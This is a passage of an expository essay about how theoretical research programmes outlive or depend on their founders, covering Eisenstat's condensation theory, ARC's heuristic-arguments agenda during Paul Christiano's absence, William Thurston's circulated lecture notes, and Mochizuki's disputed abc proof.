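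Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues prove in *Factored space models* (2024) that this holds in general. Two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that treats the factors as independent. One direction is easy to see in the example. The other is that whenever the histories overlap, some choice of biases makes the variables dependent. The theorem generalises a classical one about causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows between variables that most causality researchers use. Such a graph can have arrows from X and Y to Z, but it does not record that X and Z together determine Y. Factored spaces represent such exact relationships as naturally as random ones, so they can include a system's details and a summary of those details in one model.

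The same four outcomes also show how one might infer the direction of time. Suppose X is 1 in 20% of cases, and Y differs from X in 10% of cases whatever X is. X and Y are then strongly correlated, and one cannot tell from a causal graph of those two variables alone which came first. But X is independent of Z, which records whether the bits differ. Y is not, since the bits differ in 31% of cases when Y is 1 and in only 3% when Y is 0. One can therefore take X and Z as the factors, with Y as their XOR. Y's history is then X and Z, so X comes before Y, and Y looks like a noisy copy of X. The inference assumes that the independence of X and Z is not a coincidence.

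The 2024 paper has six authors, including Eisenstat and Leon Lang, who helped reconstruct Wentworth's agenda in 2023. It presents factored spaces as an alternative to causal graphs, so specialists in causality can compare the theory with one they already know without first learning why researchers at MIRI wanted it.

### Condensation

As with his untrollable prior, others have explained Eisenstat's theory of concepts, condensation, but this time he wrote the main text himself, a paper for the ODYSSEY 2025 conference. Demski reviewed it on LessWrong the same year, and most later explanations refer readers to that review.

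Demski describes an imaginary information desk where visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook relevant to any of the visitor's questions. The only thing to minimize is the total length of the notebooks fetched. A single compressed notebook takes up the least space, but the clerk has to fetch all of it for every question. Separate notebooks for each question repeat whatever the answers have in common.

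Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works out a case with three words. A coin toss decides whether they are about animals or tools, and each word is then one of two possibilities, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic is one bit of information, and each word adds one more. These are the costs in bits, including those of a single notebook, which Kirchner does not discuss:

| Arrangement | One word | Two words | All three |
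|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A shared notebook for the topic, and one for the rest of each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third arrangement requires the least possible reading for every combination of questions. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. His main theorem is that any two perfect condensations of the same data largely agree. For any group of questions, the notebooks that bear on all of them contain the same information in both condensations.

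The reason is the same as for Alice's and Bob's natural latents. Each word alone must reveal whatever is in its shared notebooks, as "cat" reveals that the topic is animals. Because the words are also independent once the topic is known, a rival arrangement's shared notebooks can depend only on the topic. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Eisenstat had noted the resemblance in his paper, but as far as Gillen and Chiang knew, nobody had worked it out mathematically.

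Kirchner computed the paper's score, which he thought nobody had done before. He described the paper as forty pages of mathematics with no algorithm. He used the score to compare ways of splitting a language model's internal activity into features. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. An older statistical method did better when the shared concept was a choice among fifty words, because the autoencoder used its few features for single words. Kirchner admitted that he had not tested the theory's central claim, that two good representations agree.

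Some of Eisenstat's thinking has reached the public only through Demski. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests one correct way to represent the world, and would prefer a theory of what different agents have in common. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it too identifies a correct set of concepts when one exists. Someone who read only the theorems would probably have guessed that Eisenstat held the opposite view. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), also came out of conversations with Eisenstat.

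The public text is still changing. Kirchner cites the main theorem as 4.15 and its approximate version as 5.8, while Gillen and Chiang cite them as 5.15 and 6.8, presumably because the paper gained a section. Some newer parts of the theory have also not been fully written up. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey evidently by Eisenstat, introduces "almost perfect condensation", a set of conditions under which the concepts of two imperfect representations should match closely. He has defined it differently in different places and says that "there isn't yet a good reference for this". He reports that theorems of this kind can be proved, but gives no exact statement or proof.

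Eisenstat's example involves many biased dice, where each observation is the sum of a few rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. Kirchner or Demski might well find some, since both had to work through an example before they understood the theory. Anyone who wants to prove the theorems must first settle which definition to use, and the survey encourages people making a serious effort to contact Eisenstat.

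## Heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center after Paul Christiano left

Kosoy and Wentworth still lead the agendas they began. Paul Christiano, who had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and gave it a theoretical agenda of his own. In 2024 he left for a job in the US government, and his colleagues continued the agenda for about two years before he came back.

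### The presumption of independence

The agenda is about heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure without proving the answer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but estimating how many there should be is easy. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. Someone who knows nothing about how the primality of x and x + 2 are related can treat them as independent and multiply:

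P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x = 1/(ln x)²

The expected number of pairs below N is then roughly N/(ln N)². Summing the probabilities for each x below a million gives a more precise estimate of about 6,250, but the true count is 8,169.

The estimate improves when one notices ways the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, neither x nor x + 2 would be a multiple of 3 in (2/3)² = 4/9 of cases. The actual share is 1/3, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes are smaller. All the corrections together raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250.

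Sometimes a correction overturns the estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes if it ignores the fact that one of x and x + 1 is always even. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a harder case. The simple heuristic predicts that it almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none because of a complicated identity that generates new solutions from old ones.

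The method also applies to computations. In the 2022 paper's example, a circuit with three input bits ends in an XOR gate that compares the outputs of two AND gates. If every gate's inputs were independent, each AND gate would output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

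ARC wanted to estimate the behaviour of neural networks in this way. Developers mostly judge a network by running it on many examples, which reveals little about very rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see it once. A tester who knew that the events were independent could estimate the probability of each with about three million samples in total. Christiano and colleagues also hoped that a heuristic argument would show why a network gives an answer, so that one could tell an honest report from one that only looks right. They would have preferred a formal proof, but doubted that anybody could prove much about a large network.

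### What the 2022 paper wrote down

The paper defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns its best guess of the quantity. It lists six properties a good estimator should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y.

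Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their first open problem was to find one. The second was to formalise as many convincing heuristic arguments as possible without accepting bad ones, and the third was to estimate circuit outputs better.

Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, is in an appendix. Cumulants are statistics such as means, variances and covariances, along with higher ones that describe how three or more variables vary together. The method works through a computation step by step, tracks some of the cumulants and treats the rest as zero. The appendix also explains why this is inadequate. Suppose that five quantities each have a variance of 1 and that neighbours have a covariance of 0.9. If one tracks only the neighbours, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ comes out as 5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2, although a variance cannot be negative.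 (Christiano later offered prizes for some related problems about completing matrices.)

Much of the agenda was still intuition. The paper labels two of the six properties "informal" because it does not define when an argument is irrelevant or when an argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. It also does not define a bad argument. Christiano and colleagues wanted estimators that work from structure, as a proof does, and not from samples, but they could not define the difference. They pointed out that banning randomness would not be enough, because a program can choose its samples by a fixed rule that looks random.

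They also believed that heuristic arguments are very widespread. Based on a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they guessed they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but warned readers not to take the figure too seriously.

### The handover

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models (NIST, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*). Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and previously worked at OpenAI (MATS, *Jacob Hilton*), led ARC in his absence. Eric Neyman, one of Christiano's two co-authors, had continued the work on estimators in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

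In October 2024 Hilton published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* to convey the vision behind several ARC papers and posts that seemed unrelated. It includes a diagram in which an arrow from one problem to another means that solving the first should help with the second. Some problems require solutions to all of their subproblems, while others require only one. The person who creates a research agenda usually keeps this kind of map in their head, but ARC's was drawn by Hilton, who had to decide what its researchers would do next.

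### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan assumes that everything a trained network does has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but if 11% of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

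Some of the researchers ARC talked to shared this intuition and others did not, and it was hard to argue about a principle so vague. In 2025 ARC therefore published a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

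- whenever P(C) is true, V(C, π) = 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence if the circuit shuffled its inputs as if at random. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,000, and the probability of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property because of their structure. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some such structure, and a short string can identify it.

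The advice does not have to be a proof, because V may accept a few random circuits by mistake. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

The post also describes two earlier versions that failed. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, and V could try a few inputs without any advice. In the second, the circuit had more input bits than output bits, and the coincidence was that it never output a string of zeros. Sampling no longer helped V, but random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Anyone who wants to improve the conjecture can learn from these failures why it mentions reversible circuits, which they could not have worked out from the final statement.

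ARC thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A refutation is possible, however, and might lead ARC to give up on explaining neural networks in this sense. Hilton later clarified in comments that the principle allows for ordinary luck. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by chance.

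Outsiders could now work on the agenda without first learning its philosophy. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) considered random neural networks instead of circuits. The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

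### Competing with random sampling

The conjecture says that explanations exist, but it doesn't say how good an estimate they should give. ARC chose a benchmark for this later in 2025. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, its researchers had previously had no standard by which to call a method good enough. Their new "matching sampling principle" says that for any type of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network itself, does at least as well as random sampling. For a tolerance ε, it should satisfy:

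Running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

Average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs achieves both. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which rules out sampling. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an estimate of 0 can update only for those hundred inputs, so for a network with n input bits its new estimate is 100/2ⁿ. A better estimate requires an explanation of why the output was always 1.

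ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could include the answer. The final version uses a question about a randomly chosen situation, which cannot be known when the explanation is written.

The first success was an algorithm for estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of each of several random planes. The same method also works for some random logical formulas and matrices. For random multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, the solution is cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper had called inadequate. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and the budget is ten million samples, the algorithm tracks means, variances and covariances but no third-order cumulants, since 1,000² is below ten million and 1,000³ is above it. The negative variances in the 2022 examples came from unusual combinations of variables,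 but the new benchmark requires accuracy only on average over random networks.

In 2025 these results had only been announced, and the one for perceptrons was supported only by experiments and a proof sketch. In 2026 Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called the perceptron result one of the programme's "crown jewels". ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety, are much harder. ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution for a network with one hidden layer where only the final weights are trained. Cumulant propagation probably fails there, because training can make the higher cumulants large.

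### What is still unwritten

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) acknowledges that "mechanistic" still has no definition and warns readers that they won't fully understand the concept from his post. His rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *Competing with sampling* also acknowledges the lack of a definition, but says that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Several people can now apply the distinction that Christiano and his co-authors could not define in 2022, though they cannot define it either. Collins might call this collective tacit knowledge, which survives one person's departure.

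Winer also thinks ARC's ideas about describing the structure of a trained network are half-baked. He attributes this to the lack of even one non-trivial example that anybody fully understands, not to anything lost when Christiano left. His colleagues have spent very little time on realistic data, or on how to specify an AI system's desired behaviour. He considers specification the most neglected part, because few people know both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment well enough to work on it.

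One of the original aims, which ARC came to call mechanistic anomaly detection, has nearly disappeared. In 2022, a main reason to explain a network was to notice when it gave a good-looking answer for the wrong reason. David Matolcsi, one of Kosoy's former students, published a post about the obstacles to this in May 2025, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. A year or so later, Winer lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He can't say how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. This part of the agenda had never become a precise mathematical problem, so Christiano's successors had little to work with except his original hope.

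### Christiano's return

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced in the second half of the year that he was executive director again, with Hilton as vice-president of research. He describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. In a footnote, he adopts the benchmark his colleagues set while he was away, that mechanistic estimates should improve faster than the best empirical method.

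The 2022 paper clearly helped the agenda survive. It preserved a method that its inventors considered a failure, and three years later that method solved a problem they had not yet posed. But the decision to stop looking for an estimator with all six properties, and to compete with sampling instead, came from people who had worked on the problem for years rather than from the paper. One of them, who wrote *Competing with sampling*, first came to ARC as an intern in 2022. The team therefore probably mattered more than the paper. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Christiano was away for only about two years and his former colleagues may have consulted him then.

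It is reasonable to call this the same agenda, because the belief in explanations, the main methods and the aim of estimating rare catastrophes have survived. But by 2025 several people were contributing the central problems and definitions, so it was no longer a one-person agenda. Christiano's return need not reverse that, because he will presumably have to leave much of the work to others. He still advises the government part-time, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the researchers will know within six to twelve months.

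## William Thurston's two ways of sharing a theory

Christiano's colleagues could continue his agenda because several of them had learned to think about its problems as he did. The American mathematician William Thurston (1946–2012) came to believe that spreading a way of thinking matters more than publishing theorems. In the early 1970s he proved results about foliations so quickly that other people left the field. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he circulated lecture notes, taught people how he thought and was slow to publish proofs, and that field grew. He compared the two experiences in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993), a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to separate speculation from proof.

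### Foliations

A foliation fills a space with thin layers, called leaves, as the pages of a closed book fill its volume. Thurston described it as a space made from striped fabric, with infinitely thin stripes that match along every seam. Some spaces do not allow this. To find out whether a closed surface does, one can draw a network on it and calculate the Euler characteristic:

Euler characteristic = corners − edges + faces

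The Euler characteristic of a surface divided into faces is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. The network of a cube, drawn on a sphere, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A grid of nine squares on a torus, the surface of a ring, gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. Stripes can cover a torus smoothly, but on a sphere they always break down at some point, as lines of latitude do at the poles. In any dimension, a closed space can be divided into leaves one dimension lower only if its Euler characteristic is zero. In 1976 Thurston proved that every closed space with Euler characteristic zero can be divided in this way.

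Ohshika and Papadopoulos (2020), in *A glimpse into Thurston's work*, credit Thurston with proving, in about five years, all the general existence theorems that people had hoped for. He could not write them up as fast as he proved them. His 1972 doctoral thesis never appeared in a journal. The referee asked for more explanation, and Thurston, busy proving other theorems, withdrew it.

Within a couple of years, people were advising one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Mathematicians also steered their students away, according to Scientific American's *The Mathematical Legacy of William Thurston (1946-2012)*. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

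Thurston denied that the field had run out of good questions. He thought his papers had kept newcomers out, since they relied on background that mathematicians in this young field had never standardised and gave his conclusions with little of the thinking behind them. They also contained cryptic hints, such as the remark that the Godbillon–Vey invariant, a quantity that helps to tell foliations apart, measures their "helical wobble", which meant nothing to most readers. He also blamed the way mathematicians reward one another. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed to prove theorems of their own to get credit.

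Other people confirm that the work was hard to learn. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) gathers recollections from mathematicians connected with Orsay, near Paris, where foliations were a major topic. Valentin Poénaru recalled that several people tried to explain the 1976 theorem there but got stuck before the main point, until Robert Edwards's lectures made it clear. Gilbert Levitt took a graduate course in which much of the time was spent trying to understand another of Thurston's proofs. He then studied the unpublished thesis and describes his own first paper as more or less a write-up of it.

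The obvious rival explanation is that Thurston had answered the important questions. IPM's *William P. Thurston, 1946-2012* (2012), an obituary notice, says that the area "seemed to be finished" for this reason. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that he solved all the major open problems, which eventually led to the disappearance of Orsay's foliation group. But they point out that he asked for further work in his 1976 paper, because his method produced foliations that were hard to picture. A group in Lille continued to study the Godbillon–Vey invariant, and one of its members, Gérard Duminy, soon proved an important theorem about when the invariant is zero. In 2017 Gaël Meigniez proved that in dimension four and above, a closed connected space with Euler characteristic zero has a foliation in which every leaf passes arbitrarily close to every point. The field therefore still had open questions,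 but its most famous ones had been solved, which might reasonably matter to a student choosing a thesis topic.

The French recollections also suggest that some of the people who seemed to be abandoning foliations may have been following Thurston, an explanation he does not discuss. In 1976–77 some of the Orsay mathematicians held a seminar on his new theory of surfaces, and Levitt's supervisor moved him on to foliations of surfaces.

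### The geometrization conjecture

A 3-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may be connected differently as a whole. One example is a room where a person who walks out through any wall comes back in through the opposite wall, and the floor and ceiling are connected in the same way.

Thurston wanted to classify these spaces by their geometry, as mathematicians had already done for surfaces. Every closed surface has one of three uniform geometries, as *How to see the eight Thurston geometries* (2020) recounts. The angles of a triangle add up to more than 180° in spherical geometry, exactly 180° in flat geometry and less than 180° in hyperbolic geometry. All surfaces with two or more holes are hyperbolic.

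Thurston conjectured that 3-manifolds are almost as orderly. Cutting one along certain spheres and then certain tori leaves pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. Martelli (2026), in *Geometrisation of 3-manifolds*, also puts it more briefly, saying that a 3-manifold is hyperbolic unless there is an obvious obstruction. The space around a knotted loop, for instance, is hyperbolic unless the knot can lie on an ordinary torus or winds around inside a tube that is itself knotted.

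The figure-eight knot is a good example. One can build the space around it by gluing together the faces of two tetrahedra, so that six corners of a tetrahedron's cross-section meet around each edge. In ordinary space, two faces of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 70.5°, and six such angles add up to 423°, which is too much. In hyperbolic space the angle shrinks as the tetrahedron grows. When its corners are infinitely far away, the angle is exactly 60°, and the pieces fit:

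6 × 60° = 360°

The conjecture also answers Henri Poincaré's 1904 question of whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed 3-manifold in which every loop can shrink to a point. Such a manifold contains none of the tori used for cutting in the conjecture, so after any cuts along spheres, each piece has a single geometry. Of the eight geometries, only the spherical one allows a closed space in which every loop can shrink to a point.

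In *Three dimensional manifolds, Kleinian groups and hyperbolic geometry*, Thurston (1982) hoped that his conjecture would guide research better than Poincaré's question had. It applied to every 3-manifold, so people could test it on as many examples as they liked. Thurston had done this himself with a computer program that looked for hyperbolic structures. He saw a pattern in its output and could then show by hand that the exceptions had other geometries. He had also proved the conjecture for Haken manifolds, a large class whose members can be cut along suitable surfaces until only balls remain.

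### Lecture notes for 1,200 people

Few topologists were ready for this. Most regarded hyperbolic geometry as an obscure side branch, and a distinguished colleague told Poénaru that it was just "a gadget". As Thurston put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". He started writing notes for his graduate course at Princeton and sent them to a few people. Others asked for copies, and eventually he was mailing a new instalment to about 1,200 people every couple of months. The topology group in Orsay kept bound copies in an office where visiting mathematicians had to sign papers, so topologists from all over France came across them.

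Many readers held seminars on the notes. They usually told Thurston that the notes were beautiful but that they had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. Explaining the proof in person could also be slow. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts took two minutes with topologists and an hour with analysts, and others the reverse. Nobody there could follow certain other parts in less than an hour.

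According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, Dennis Sullivan, another American mathematician, probably understood Thurston's ideas better than anyone else in France. He and Thurston ran a seminar in Colorado in 1980–81 that covered every aspect of the proof for Haken manifolds. Shortly afterwards Sullivan decided to lecture on the whole proof in California. He woke around midnight to prepare and soon had more questions than answers. At about 4 a.m. he telephoned Thurston, for whom it was 7 a.m., and called again after Thurston had taken his children to school. They did this every day, and by eight each morning Sullivan had two lectures ready. After a year of instruction, he still needed to talk to the person who had made the proof work, much as Collins's laser builders did.

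Thurston published substantial parts of the proof but got almost no response. He spent most of his effort explaining concepts and was slow to publish, or even state, other theorems he could prove. This left others room to earn credit. Francis Bonahon, for example, proved a major conjecture from the notes, and several people found new proofs for Haken manifolds. Sullivan, too, says Thurston delayed a definitive text because his papers had "tsunamied" the study of foliations.

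It is less clear how much of this Thurston planned. He left his thesis unpublished in 1972, before he had any reason to worry about driving other mathematicians out of a field. He also never delivered a manuscript of the lectures he gave at an Italian summer school in 1976. In 1998, Michel Boileau heard him say that what he had in mind was much more beautiful than what he could put on paper. Someone who finds writing this unsatisfying will probably publish late, whatever he believes about credit, and Thurston regretted not having published more.

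The delays made things harder for other people. Boileau heard Thurston lecture in 1984 on extending the conjecture to orbifolds, which are like manifolds but may have certain kinds of sharp points and edges. He understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began to write out a complete proof.

### What a paper loses

Thurston argued that mathematical understanding is held mainly by a community and that documents only support it. One specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in a few minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a talk, and as a paper it may run to 15 or 20 pages and take days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and find out what the other person has missed. A writer has to translate ideas into symbols that the reader must then translate back.

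Thurston illustrated this with seven ways of thinking about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, and what one sees when looking at the graph through ever stronger microscopes. Once people turn these ideas into formal definitions, the differences between them start to disappear. A group can preserve the original ideas for years by talking, but newcomers tend to take the written version literally, and the formalism gradually replaces the thinking. Thurston was thinking mostly of geometry, and suspected that written work in more algebraic fields comes closer to how people think.

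The Orsay seminar on surfaces is a useful test because its members started from written notes. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, these contained definitions, pictures and statements of results, but not the proofs. The group worked out most of the details. But the theory needed a boundary for Teichmüller space, the space of all hyperbolic geometries on a given surface, and they could not find the right way to attach one. Specialists suggested several methods, but none worked. In 1978 Thurston met members of the group in the Swiss Alps and gave them the right hint in half an hour. Their book on the theory came out the following year.

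Collins would probably call the hint relational knowledge, since Thurston could presumably have written it down if he had known what the group needed. The group still got much further using written sources than any of the laser builders did. If this seminar is typical, Thurston's claim applies more to the few hardest steps in a theory than to the theory as a whole.

Thurston also thought mathematicians are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at sensing where it might be weak. The failed proof about natural latents partly supports this view, since one reader distrusted the false step that Harwood and Gillen at first accepted.

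### The 24 questions

Thurston's 1982 article also listed 24 questions, so readers knew which problems he thought were worth working on. The most important was the geometrization conjecture itself. Grigori Perelman proved it in three papers posted in 2002 and 2003, using methods that Martelli describes as analytic and completely different from Thurston's. Thurston had written in 1993 that a general proof was unlikely to be an extension of his own proof for Haken manifolds. Still, the people who learned his way of thinking had helped to show why the conjecture mattered.

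Another question was whether every hyperbolic 3-manifold has a finite cover that fibres over the circle. A manifold fibres over the circle if one can build it by stacking copies of a surface and gluing the top of the stack to the bottom. A finite cover is a larger manifold that wraps around the original a fixed number of times. Ian Agol proved in a paper published in 2013 that every hyperbolic 3-manifold has such a cover, with fundamental contributions from Daniel Wise. The question had been open for three decades, during which mathematicians knew from Thurston's theorem about surface bundles exactly when a manifold that fibres over the circle is hyperbolic.

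Thurston seems to have enjoyed seeing others go further than he had. At a conference for John Milnor's eightieth birthday, he and Sullivan listened to Jeremy Kahn explain his proof with Vladimir Markovic that every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold contains a certain kind of surface. Sullivan recognised techniques Thurston had introduced more than thirty years earlier. Thurston whispered that he had "missed the 'offset' step", a shift in how one glues the pieces of the surface together.

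### Did the sharing make the difference?

Thurston is both the subject of this comparison and its main source, and he wrote the essay partly to correct how Jaffe and Quinn had portrayed his work. The French recollections support most of his facts, though they come from admirers writing decades later. They differ on small points, such as whether Thurston or someone who had attended his course wrote the notes behind the Orsay seminar. His claim that people left foliations for lack of credit has much weaker support than his claim that the papers were hard. Sullivan's remark about the "tsunami" supports the claim about credit, but Sullivan was a close friend and wrote it after Thurston's death, when the essay had been public for almost twenty years.

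The two fields also differed in ways unrelated to Thurston's writing. Foliation theory already had an active community with well-known open problems, and whenever he solved one, other people lost a problem they might have solved. No existing group was pursuing his approach to 3-manifolds, so he had fewer competitors to discourage. Thurston said in 2010 that he had "tried hard to prove" the central theorem, so he did not leave it to others out of generosity.

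Thurston's position had also changed. He did much of his work on foliations as a student or shortly after his doctorate, but became a full professor at Princeton in 1974. The American Mathematical Society (AMS, 2012) counts 33 doctoral students over his career and notes that many of those from Princeton still worked in areas he had influenced. More people might have stayed in foliations if he had kept working on them and supervised a dozen theses on the subject.

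Thurston's theory of surfaces makes a better comparison, because it attracted some of the same French mathematicians in the same decade. He circulated an outline, others wrote out the proofs, and the subject flourished. Much the same happened in holomorphic dynamics, the study of repeatedly applying a function of complex numbers. Thurston never finished his manuscript on a central theorem in the field, so Adrien Douady and John Hubbard wrote up the proof. Both cases suggest that leaving work for others does not harm a field and may help it, although people may simply have preferred these newer subjects.

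Thurston's approach requires the architect of a theory to give up some control. He became somewhat disengaged from 3-manifolds as the subject developed, and regretted not having done more to promote the people working on it. But he thought some disengagement was almost inevitable, because an architect who really wants to hand a research direction over to others has to stop thinking very hard about it.

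## Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Thurston explained his theory mainly by talking to people and left much of it unwritten. Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, instead wrote his theory out at great length. He developed it on his own and posted it in 2012 as a proof of the abc conjecture. Specialists still disagree in 2026 about whether the proof is correct, which suggests that even a very long text can't replace a theorist's explanations.

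### The conjecture

The abc conjecture dates from 1985. It concerns the equation a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Multiply together all the primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime only once, and call the product d. In 5 + 16 = 21 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, ten times as large as c. For c to exceed d, high powers of small primes have to come together in one sum, which is rare. The most extreme example anybody has found is:

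2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵

Here c is 6,436,343 and d is only 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042, so c is about d^1.63.

Infinitely many sums have c larger than d, including every sum in the series that begins 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729. But according to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, only finitely many sums have c larger than d raised to that exponent.

Many other results would follow. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, as in Fermat's Last Theorem, then d is at most abc, which is less than c³. So if n is 6 or more, cⁿ is larger than d², and the conjecture with an exponent of 2 allows only finitely many such solutions.

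### Four papers and a small circle of readers

The four papers appeared without warning on Mochizuki's website on 30 August 2012, according to Asahi Shimbun's *ABC予想証明、異例の長期検証 数学者も「理解不能」*. He had worked alone for some 20 years on the theory behind them, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), according to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*. The published version is more than 700 pages long, according to NHK's *数学「ABC予想」新たな証明理論の研究発展させる論文に賞創設* (2023), and it relies on a large body of his earlier work.

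Readers had to learn what Hodge theaters, Frobenioids, prime-strips and log-shells were before they could follow the argument. Spektrum describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by terse proofs that the result follows from the definitions. Joseph Oesterlé, who helped formulate the conjecture, told Asahi Shimbun that he could not understand the papers. Unlike Collins's laser builders, who knew when their laser did not work, one mathematician could not tell which part he or she had failed to understand.

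Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain the theory, but others tried to explain it. An interim report by Project LANA (2026), an international group examining the proof, describes their efforts. Go Yamashita, Yuichiro Hoshi and Mohamed Saidi helped with seminars and surveys, and from 2015 there were international workshops in Kyoto, Beijing, Oxford and Kyoto again. People who had studied the theory praised its originality and warned newcomers not to trust their existing geometric intuition. Many outside experts still could not work out what they would need to check. In 2020 about ten people in the world were said to understand the theory, and Live Science's *'Alien's language' problem that stumped mathematicians for decades* later put the number who understood it to any extent at about 20.

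Mochizuki's explanation is that readers need long study under someone who already knows the theory. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) contrasts professional training with "ChatGPT-type 'hallucinations'". Zhou Zhongpeng, a software engineer who had left a doctorate in graph theory, is a partial counterexample. He studied IUT in his spare time and over five months wrote a paper with refinements and new applications, which impressed Mochizuki. A determined reader can apparently learn to use the theory mostly from the texts. But Zhou built on Mochizuki's results, so his paper cannot show whether the disputed step is sound.

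### What the disputed step has to do

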